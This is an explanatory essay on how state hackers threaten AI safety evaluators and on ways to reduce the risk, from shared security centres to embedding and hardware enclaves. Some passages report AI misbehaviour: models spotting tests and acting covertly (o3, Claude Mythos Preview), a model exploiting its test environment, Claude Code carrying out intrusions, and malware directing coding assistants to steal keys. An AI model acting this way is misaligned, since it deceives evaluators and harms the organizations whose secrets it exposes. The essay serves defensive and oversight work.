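Governments have warned small nonprofits about state hackers for years. In May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Canada, Estonia, Finland, Japan and the UK published *Mitigating cyber threats with limited resources*, a guide for civil society. It describes nonprofits, think tanks and academic groups as facing a high threat with little capacity to defend themselves. Many have no IT staff and lack basics such as multi-factor authentication.

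That description only partly fits AI evaluators. The agencies were mainly concerned with groups that defend human rights and democracy, which some governments hack to intimidate or spy on them. METR's defences are also much better than those of the organizations in the guidance. The agencies admit that nobody can measure the threat accurately, partly because small organizations rarely have the commercial security products that would record an attack.

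Microsoft warns customers when it sees state hackers targeting them. According to the 2025 edition of its yearly security report, think tanks and nongovernmental organizations received 7% of these warnings, the fourth-largest share of any sector, while IT companies received the largest, 26% (Microsoft, 2025). Think tanks and nongovernmental organizations received 13% of the warnings about Russian hackers, 9% of those about Chinese hackers, 8% for North Korean and 3% for Iranian. In the 2026 edition, the Iranian figure was 8%, according to Ynet's *רק ארה"ב לפנינו*.

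These percentages show how states divide their attention among sectors. An evaluator can't calculate its own risk from them without knowing how many think tanks and nongovernmental organizations are among Microsoft's customers. An evaluator's sector is also unclear, since METR could count as a nonprofit, a research body or an IT organization. But all three are among the four sectors that states target most.

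### Campaigns against AI specialists

Some state-linked hackers have targeted people for their work on AI. In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint found a campaign that used SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, the wider campaign targeted people in universities, companies and government, but the May messages went to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organization. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* says that OpenAI employees were among the targets.

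The evidence that a state was involved in that case is limited. Chinese-speaking operators had used the program before, but Proofpoint could not link the campaign to a specific government objective with high confidence.

Proofpoint was more definite about a campaign it described in October 2026, attributing it to a Chinese group it calls TA419. From July 8, the group emailed AI specialists while posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and later as a foreign policy expert (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). The emails invited them to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a nonexistent Senate report.

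In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*. Proofpoint has not confirmed that any of these attempts succeeded.

The first email contained nothing harmful. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to what looked like a shared document with a Microsoft login window on top. The fake window sent everything the victim typed to Microsoft's real login service and returned the service's responses. The victim logged in normally, and the hackers collected the password, the one-time code and the session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in.

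Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, received one of the July emails. It felt slightly off to him, so he asked other people in the field about it, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were interested in American policymaking as well as stealing technology.

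This is fairly close to the situation of AI evaluators. METR has a policy team, and anyone who tests Claude would find an invitation to comment on it quite ordinary. However, the fewer than ten known targets were experts on regulation and export controls.

CrowdStrike's figures suggest a broader interest in AI technology. The company links China to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies. The Washington Times (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's claim that the hackers want AI capabilities China "cannot build fast enough" by itself. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the percentage doesn't show whether the total number of intrusions rose.

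No public report appears to attribute an attack on an AI safety evaluator to a state. METR thought the hackers who targeted it in May 2026 wanted money. That motive doesn't rule out a government, because North Korea's hackers steal to raise revenue and Russia's increasingly use criminals' tools. But nothing METR has published points to either country. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy would try to avoid detection.

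### How AI changes the attacker's costs

States have always had a limited number of skilled hackers and had to save them for important targets. This may have protected small evaluators more than any of their own controls did, but AI is reducing the scarcity of skilled hackers.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. The hackers still had to check the model's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

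AI could let a state attack small targets that it previously had no time for. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 100 hackers and a typical intrusion takes ten of them two months, so it can run 60 intrusions a year. If AI does 80 percent of the work, the same people can run 300, which is enough to reach an evaluator that is 200th on the state's list. Real operations would not speed up in exact proportion, because some of the remaining work, such as deciding which stolen files matter, still needs experienced people.

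In Microsoft's 2025 report, people clicked on 54% of phishing emails that AI had produced automatically, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. After a break-in, attackers look for more credentials, move to other machines and copy data. AI has cut parts of that work from days to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, which covers Microsoft's 2026 report. METR's 12-hour limit for unresolved alerts may be too long against an attacker working at that speed.

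Attackers can also use the victim's own AI tools. In August 2025, attackers hid malware called s1ngularity in software packages that programmers commonly install. Help Net Security doesn't say whether they were criminals or spies. The malware looked for AI coding assistants on each infected computer and instructed them to search for passwords and keys. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Evaluators' staff use such assistants heavily, and their computers may hold keys much more valuable than a typical programmer's.

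But the same report gives small organizations some reason for hope. Microsoft found old methods of attack used at greater speed and scale, but no new ones. Its testers say that most of what they exploit has nothing to do with AI, and they blame "too much standing access, too loosely enforced". A small evaluator can fix that problem without a large budget. In the report's most impressive demonstration, two AI models took over an entire simulated company network in 32 steps, but nobody was defending the network.

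### The argument from the weakest holder

The pessimistic case assumes that attackers choose the weakest organization that has what they want. Some evidence supports this. Microsoft saw a modest increase in Russian attacks on smaller businesses in countries that support Ukraine, and suggested that the hackers might see them as easy "pivot points" into larger organizations. The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also reportedly did so through a contractor.

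However, the premise holds only among organizations that have the same asset. An evaluator that doesn't hold a model's weights can't be the easiest place to steal them. It may well be the easiest place to steal a key to a helpful-only model, though the developer's employees and other contractors could also be the easiest targets.

The argument also rests on the premise that a small staff can't match a state's resources. An evaluator with 50 employees and a few security specialists would lose to the 100 people in RAND's fourth category of attacker, let alone the 1,000 in its fifth.

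Most state operations are much weaker than that. Ynet reports that in the Iranian operations Microsoft observed, more than 99% of first attempts to enter cloud systems consisted of trying common passwords on large numbers of accounts. That figure somewhat overstates how common weak operations are, because a single campaign of this kind produces a huge number of attempts. TA419 adapted its fake login window from a free tool. A small evaluator targeted by a state may therefore not face that state's best team, and it should be able to survive many of the attacks it does face.

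The last premise, which seems correct, is that even developers don't claim to stop the most capable states. Neither Anthropic's 2025 standard nor Google DeepMind's highest recommended level included that claim. If companies with such large budgets can't promise this, a nonprofit can't either.

If a state's best team could break into the developer anyway, keeping evaluators out would not stop that team from getting the developer's secrets. Evaluators add the most risk from attackers who can breach an evaluator but not the developer. As developers improve their security, more attackers fall into this group, and the evaluators' weaknesses matter more. If a developer reached RAND's fourth security level while its evaluators stayed at the second, many state-sponsored groups would have a good reason to target the evaluators instead.

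### Holding less, for less time

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that an evaluator can hold fewer sensitive assets than a developer, keep them for less time, and notice misuse sooner. These three points are not equally convincing.

Holding less data is the most reliable defense because it limits the loss however skilled the attacker is. If an evaluator produces transcripts at a steady rate and deletes them after three months instead of three years, a thief who takes everything will get a twelfth as many.

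An evaluator that deletes old transcripts can't search them later, and Anthropic needed old transcripts to discover that its models had attacked real companies. The evaluator could instead move them to encrypted storage with no internet connection, though somebody would then have to fetch them for every new search.

Shortening an evaluator's access helps more against attackers who break in briefly than against those who can stay hidden. Suppose an evaluator has a sensitive key for three weeks at a time, three times a year. A criminal who broke in on a random day and left again would have about a one in six chance of finding the key, because it exists for only nine weeks out of 52. A spy who could stay hidden would wait for the next evaluation and take the key then.

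Noticing misuse sooner is the weakest part of the reply. METR took three weeks to notice even a thief who was spending heavily, and a state could be much harder to detect.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Developers often use several evaluators, and each one adds to the risk of a breach. Nobody has published a figure for how often states or anyone else break into evaluators, so every number in this example is invented.

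Suppose eight evaluators have sensitive access to a developer's models, and each has a 5% chance of a serious break-in during a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all eight avoid one is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 34%. Over five years, it would be about 87%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one break-in in a year |
|---|---|
| Eight evaluators at 5% | 34% |
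| Four evaluators at 5% | 19% |
| Eight evaluators at 2% | 15% |
| Four evaluators at 2% | 8% |
| Seven evaluators at 2% and one at 20% | 31% |
| Eight evaluators at 5%, including a 2% chance of a shared failure | 24% |

Halving the number of evaluators helps less than improving the security of all eight. In the row with one careless evaluator, the other seven are much safer than in the first row, yet the total risk is almost the same. A developer in this position would reduce the risk more by helping or dropping that one evaluator than by any further work with the other seven.

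The last row covers risks that are not independent. Evaluators may use the same cloud company, login service or testing software, and a single flaw could expose them all. Suppose such a flaw has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and each evaluator's own risk is lower, so that its total is still 5%. The chance of at least one break-in falls to 24%, but the chance that all eight evaluators suffer one in the same year rises from about 1 in 26 billion to about 1 in 50. The average stays at 0.4 break-ins a year, but they are concentrated in fewer years.

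These percentages don't reflect how much harm each break-in would do. To compare the evaluators with the developer, suppose that losing the weights would do 1,000 points of harm and a break-in at an evaluator would do 10. If the developer has a 1% yearly chance of losing its weights, its expected harm is 10 points a year. The eight evaluators together add 0.4 × 10, or 4 points a year.

If the evaluators held so little that a break-in did only 2 points of harm, they would add 0.8 points a year. Achieving the same result through better defences would mean cutting their chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, which would probably be much harder.

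This calculation can change if attackers use an evaluator's access to break into the developer. If one evaluator break-in in 100 led to the theft of the weights, it would add 0.4 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 4 points, as much as all the direct harm in the original example. So a developer should worry about what an evaluator's accounts can reach inside the company at least as much as about the evaluator's transcripts.

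The same formula describes the benefit of having more evaluators. If each has a 20% chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw before release, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 83% with eight evaluators and 59% with four. A developer that cut its evaluators from eight to four to improve security would give up a good deal of safety testing. It could avoid some of this loss by keeping all eight and giving its most sensitive models to only two or three of them.

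### Keeping a state out

Withstanding a state-level attacker could mean keeping the attackers out, limiting what they get, or catching them. A small evaluator might do well at one of these and badly at another.

A careful evaluator can probably keep out simpler state operations. For example, TA419's fake window would fail against the FIDO2 logins that METR requires. Proofpoint recommends FIDO2 logins to organizations the group might target, and Microsoft (2026) counts them among the best safeguards against cyberattacks in general.

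A security key doesn't stop every kind of phishing. Russian, Iranian and Chinese state hackers have all used what Microsoft calls device code phishing, including against nongovernmental organizations. Some services let people log in on a device without a keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code into a web page on their phone. The hackers start such a login themselves and persuade the victim to enter the code. The victim uses the real website, and may use a security key, but the login gives the hackers' device access. Microsoft saw 93% of the cases from the year covered by its 2025 report in the second half of that year. An evaluator that doesn't need this kind of login can turn it off.

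Some attacks are beyond what a small organization can reasonably prevent. In March 2026 a state-sponsored group that Microsoft links to North Korea tampered with Axios, an open-source component that programmers use in their own software. A 30-person evaluator can delay updates or limit which packages its staff install, but it can't inspect every line of code it depends on.

North Korea has also placed tens of thousands of remote workers in companies around the world under false identities. Employers used to catch them by their poor forgeries, accents or lack of online history, but Microsoft says AI now helps them overcome all three. An evaluator that hires remote engineers quickly would be vulnerable, even with background checks like METR's. Meeting every new employee in person before granting sensitive access would be a cheap precaution.

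A state that really wanted to get into a particular evaluator, and was willing to spend a year on it, would probably succeed.

### Limiting the loss and noticing it

Small evaluators are most likely to succeed at limiting the loss from an attack. If the developer restricts an access key to one model, one network and a few weeks, those limits still apply after an attacker has got past every other defense.

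An evaluator cannot avoid holding some sensitive information. It has to see a model's worst answers to report on them, so it will have dangerous material on its systems for a few weeks unless the work takes place on the developer's systems. Its staff will also remember what they know about the developer's methods after their access ends.

A state attacker's greatest advantage is in avoiding detection. A good spy uses real credentials during working hours and copies small amounts of data. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks*, Microsoft found that in several sectors the time between a break-in and its discovery grew in 2026. Some of the organizations that took longer have far more security staff than METR.

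Even so, spies have to look around once they are inside, which gives the defender a chance to detect them. In 52.2% of the intrusions Microsoft studied that began with a valid account, the attackers went on to collect more credentials. An evaluator can leave a fake API key where an intruder would look for a real one. No employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt to do so almost certainly means a break-in, and the evaluator avoids the many false alarms that ordinary monitoring produces. The fake key costs very little, but it won't catch an intruder who already knows which real key to take.

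Even under zero data retention, the developer could also help by recording when a key was used, from which network and how often, without storing prompts. It could then compare these records with the evaluator's schedule.

### Help from governments

Governments already offer some support to small organizations at risk. CISA (2024) announced a website for "high-risk communities", with a list of local volunteer programmes and free or discounted security tools. It acknowledged that many civil society groups cannot afford to invest much in security. CISA's *High-Risk Communities* also offers Project Upskill, a set of simple lessons for people without technical training.

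This would do little for METR or Irregular, whose staff know how to set up a password manager. The agencies' joint guidance lists ten priorities, such as prompt updates, phishing-resistant logins and closing unused accounts. These are sensible, but METR says it already follows several of them. The guidance also lists two emergency helplines, run by Access Now and Amnesty International, but these mainly serve human rights defenders and might not have time to help an AI company.

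Government intelligence would be more useful. METR learned that it was under attack in May 2026 because somebody warned it. An intelligence agency watching a hostile group could give such a warning earlier and say what the group was looking for. Governments could also test an evaluator's defenses by attacking its systems, with its permission, using the methods of state attackers, or lend it a secure building for its most sensitive tests. Few private consultants could provide this kind of help.

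Government help with security could reduce an evaluator's independence. A government that monitored an evaluator's network might learn confidential facts about a model before the public did, and it might want to use the model for its own hacking. If officials could withdraw their protection, the evaluator might hesitate to publish a report that embarrassed them. Security clearance requirements could exclude foreign researchers and restrict for years what employees say in public. A Chinese or European developer might refuse to work with an evaluator protected by an American agency.

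Government warnings pose the least risk to an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator gives up nothing in return. Government tests of its defences are acceptable if the evaluator chooses when they happen and who sees the results. Permanent government monitoring would be hard to reconcile with independent work.

### Sharing the cost

Evaluators could buy some of this protection together. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Eight evaluators doing this separately would need about 40 people, more than METR's whole staff in August 2025. A joint centre with two people always on duty could serve all eight with about ten employees.

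A shared centre would also notice patterns that one organization would miss. A single strange invitation to join a committee means little, but if three evaluators received it in the same week, the centre could warn the other five. Engler caught the impostor in roughly this way, by asking around.

The main danger is the shared failure in the calculation above. A company with access to eight evaluators' networks would be a better target for a state than any single evaluator. The agencies advise civil society groups to check how outside security providers connect to their systems, and to require the providers by contract to report their own breaches. Evaluators could reduce the danger further by keeping separate login systems, so that the centre could watch their networks but not change them.

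Developers could easily afford to fund the centre, but an evaluator that relied on OpenAI for its security might find it hard to criticize OpenAI. Better sources would be charitable donors or a fund into which all developers paid fixed amounts without choosing which evaluators benefited.

The centre could work from login records, network traffic volumes and counts of API requests, without reading transcripts. But it would still learn which evaluator was busy and roughly when, and METR keeps the timing of its tests of unreleased models secret even from most of its own staff.

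## Arrangements that keep sensitive material with the developer

A small evaluator probably can't keep out a determined state attacker, but it will have little worth stealing if the developer keeps the sensitive material on its own systems and the evaluator works on it there. The evaluator might use a restricted remote connection, work in the developer's offices, or use a sealed computing environment that hides each side's secrets from the other. All of these reduce what the evaluator has to protect, but they can also make it more dependent on the company it is supposed to check.

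### A narrow remote connection

Most evaluators already access models through an API, so the developer mainly has to restrict what that access allows. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls that other industries use for visiting auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically and an audit trail of who connected and what they did. The developer would run nearly all of these controls, which fits the division of work that Hurel and colleagues propose.

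Researchers can run fairly deep tests even through a narrow connection to a model. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether the model recognizes that it is being tested can send a set of prompts and ask for the activations at one layer. The developer's software runs the prompts and returns the activations, while the weights stay with the developer.

Keeping the weights with the developer protects them from a dishonest evaluator and from anyone who breaks into an honest evaluator's systems. It does much less to protect transcripts, which the evaluator still receives and stores. The interface can also reveal more than the developer intends. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words to work out details of its architecture, such as its size.

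Brief access makes tests worse. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an evaluator with so little time has little chance to repeat a test that went wrong.

The evaluator also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the same one the public will get and that the developer isn't storing the evaluator's questions, because it can't easily check either one.

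### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. They define the problem with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

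P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Activations are a simple example of the first overlap, because the owner wants to hide them and the evaluator needs them. The second overlap arises because a developer's security requirements can expose the evaluator's test questions, which the developer has no legitimate need to read. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling information securely, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work.

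Evaluators have good reasons to hide their questions. Xu and colleagues, cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Some questions, particularly those about weapons or hacking, are also dangerous in themselves.

Even the method of a test can be worth hiding from the developer. Bucknall and his co-authors compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests from details such as steering wheel position and reduced emissions during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

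Zero data retention works only if the developer keeps its word, and it isn't clear that an outsider could verify that. As a precaution, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the developer's interface.

There are two reasonable objections to secret tests. An evaluator could use the secrecy to hide poor work, although an accreditation body could inspect the questions without publishing them. Secrecy also limits help from developers, who know their own models best. After an early audit by the organization that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already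 knew. That seems right for a fixed set of questions, which loses its value once it leaks, but less convincing for an exploratory investigation, where the developer's advice might save weeks.

### The case for deeper access

Evaluators are also asking to see more of the material developers most want to protect. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that ordinary tests are becoming less useful because models increasingly recognize them. A deceptive model that detected a test could behave well until its release.

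In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning to see whether considering that it might be in a test affected the model's behavior. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed passages in which it considered this possibility, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment.

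Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model suspected a test without mentioning it, compared with 0.8% in which it stated the suspicion.

Apollo therefore wants access to activations and to any internal tool that a developer uses to make a model less aware of being tested. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it specializes in tests for deception, but some of the strongest supporting figures come from Anthropic's own research.

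Parity would undo much of the benefit of a narrow connection. To address this, Apollo suggests that the most sensitive tests could take place in "protected and isolated evaluation environments", but it leaves the design of those environments to other researchers.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Hosting evaluators in-house is the most direct way to give them deep access without sending them anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

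The negotiations were harder than these statements suggested. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

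Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that a team from METR had begun work. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
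| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Task | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training snapshots, training data and monitoring systems | Selected models, alignment tests and their results |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
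| Publication | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the METR terms. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic reserves these terms for its top tier of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish.

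METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

### What embedding protects

Someone who broke into METR's network would find much less sensitive material from an embedded project than from an ordinary remote evaluation. The developer can also manage the evaluators' laptops, monitor their accounts for hijacking, and close those accounts on the project's last day.

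The people are harder to secure, because each becomes an insider whom a spy could bribe or deceive. A ban on working at two developers at once would reduce the chance that secrets pass between them, but there are few qualified evaluators, and one of them, METR, appears on both companies' lists. A 30-person nonprofit could more easily work under a ban that applied to individual employees, followed by a few months away from competing projects, than one that applied to the whole organization.

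Evaluators also cannot study the material at their own pace. The team that METR and Redwood Research sent to examine OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Its members had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

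An embedded team has to trust the developer even more than a remote team does, because it uses machines the developer runs to read records the developer provides. If the developer owns the team's laptops, it can technically read any draft report stored on them. A contract could forbid this, but the evaluator would struggle to tell whether the developer had complied.

### How protected computation works

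A trusted execution environment, or enclave, replaces some of this trust in the developer with trust in a chip. Trask and colleagues explain the steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each processor and publishes certificates that let anyone recognize the processor's digital signature.
2. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that runs the machine can't read it.
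3. As each layer of software loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
4. The processor signs a report of these fingerprints. Each party compares them with the ones it expects, and sends its secrets only if they match.

The fingerprints are useful only if the parties know what the software does. Ideally all of it is public, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. In an evaluation, however, both sides may have private code as well as private data. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, and the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can therefore accept code it can't read, because it knows the code can't copy the test questions.

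Collusion between the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could break the resulting guarantee, but so could a leaked chip secret or a bug in any layer of the software. The paper's claim that only collusion could break it is therefore slightly optimistic by its own account.

### The first test of a proprietary model

Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, took part in an early trial in 2024. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing sensitive material. The evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But the sample had only five rows, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

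Google announced a more serious test in August 2026. The company's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

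Google sent the weights and the evaluators sent their prompts over encrypted connections into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff judged them.

The pilot shows that two organizations can agree on such a test and complete it with real secrets. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot reveals little about Gemini. The report was written largely by Google and its partners, and nobody else appears to have checked the system.

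The pilot fell short of its own design in several ways. Rewriting Gemini to use only public software components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that it could not inspect or restrict to the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, and Google's own service verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the evidence that the enclave was genuine. The chips, which other companies made, still gave the evaluator some protection, but the evaluator had to trust Google far more than the general design requires. Google could reduce the trust required by using another company's cloud and letting evaluators check the chipmakers' signatures themselves, though it might not want to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

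The arrangement protects Google's weights from the evaluator and from anyone who hacks the evaluator. AVERI still needed its own security because it held the prompts beforehand and the answers afterwards. If the model had produced instructions for a weapon, those instructions would have been on AVERI's systems.

An enclave could also make containment harder. Trask and colleagues speculate that it would halt a model that tampered with its test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the processor takes the fingerprints they describe when software loads, so a model that exploited a bug in running software, as OpenAI's models did in July, might not change them. If the developer can't see a run, it also can't stop one that goes wrong, so the monitor would have to run inside the enclave too.

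### The glass-box design

The Google pilot only compared prompts and answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a way to let evaluators examine a model's internal workings in an enclave. It calls this a "de facto glass-box" evaluation, and the design has three parts:

- an enclave that holds the model;
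- a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical signals but not the raw weights;
- a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave.

The paper includes a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. It claims that the controlled exit caps how much of the model an evaluator could extract, not that it prevents extraction. It also describes three ways to divide trust between the parties, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

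Limiting what leaves the enclave can greatly reduce how much the developer discloses. Suppose, for illustration, that one layer of a model produces 10,000 activations for each word, at two bytes each. Exporting them for a million words would release 20 gigabytes, which might help someone reconstruct part of the model. If the evaluator instead runs a probe inside the enclave and exports one two-byte score per word, only two megabytes leave. However, the evaluator then has to know in advance what it wants to measure.

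The paper calls the underlying hardware ready for production. The interface for evaluators is still a design that somebody has to build and test.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a prototype of a very similar design. It ran GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) on eight Nvidia H200 processors, with software that reads activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the overhead of the protection at 33 to 38% in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Their detailed timings are apparently for another model, with the GLM-5.1 figures in brackets.

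| Set-up | Time without protection | Time with protection | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| Slower mode, no activations read | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Slower mode, activations read | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The total slowdown is larger than the percentages indicate. The software that reads activations has to switch off a shortcut that normally lets the processors replay a recorded sequence of instructions. That alone makes the model about 3.5 times slower, and with encryption added it takes nearly five times as long as in normal, unprotected use. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could keep the shortcut for most layers. Even without that improvement, an evaluator that runs a few thousand prompts could probably tolerate the delay.

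The prototype is good evidence that the method works on a large model. It doesn't test whether a skilled attacker could extract the weights, or whether a leading developer would agree to put its best model in such a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use.

### Who controls the examination

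The main objection to keeping all sensitive material with the developer is that the developer then controls its own evaluation. It can choose the evaluator and decide which records to show, and it may be able to watch the work and learn what the evaluator suspects.

Critics can point to OpenAI's terms, under which Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio, that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

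Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is somewhat reasonable, since a single employee may be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that most often embarrasses companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves and can be used to describe how serious this problem is.

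| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and wider checks of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
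| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, no evaluator can currently rule out that a developer is deceiving it in some important way. The 2026 pilots don't change that, although METR's access at Anthropic seems to come closer to the second level than a remote test would.

Brundage and his co-authors think deep access and secrecy can coexist. A company could show its most sensitive documents to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI model could summarize the material. The choice of model would matter, since a developer's own model might leave out what the developer wants to hide. *Auditor in a box* offers a partial solution with working code. An open-source model runs in an enclave and carries out only the instructions both sides have agreed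 on. Such a model could also search an evaluator's conversations for signs of a stolen key without revealing the conversations to the developer. It might still misinterpret the material, and somebody might trick it.

Another answer is to let evaluators say what they were not allowed to see. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This should discourage pointless secrecy, because a report full of disclosed gaps would look bad. But readers still wouldn't know what the missing information was.

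Enclaves address a different part of the objection, because they can stop a developer from reading the test questions and can prove which software ran. They can't prove that customers later get the same model unless the developer also provides such proof for its public service. They also can't help establish what people did, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

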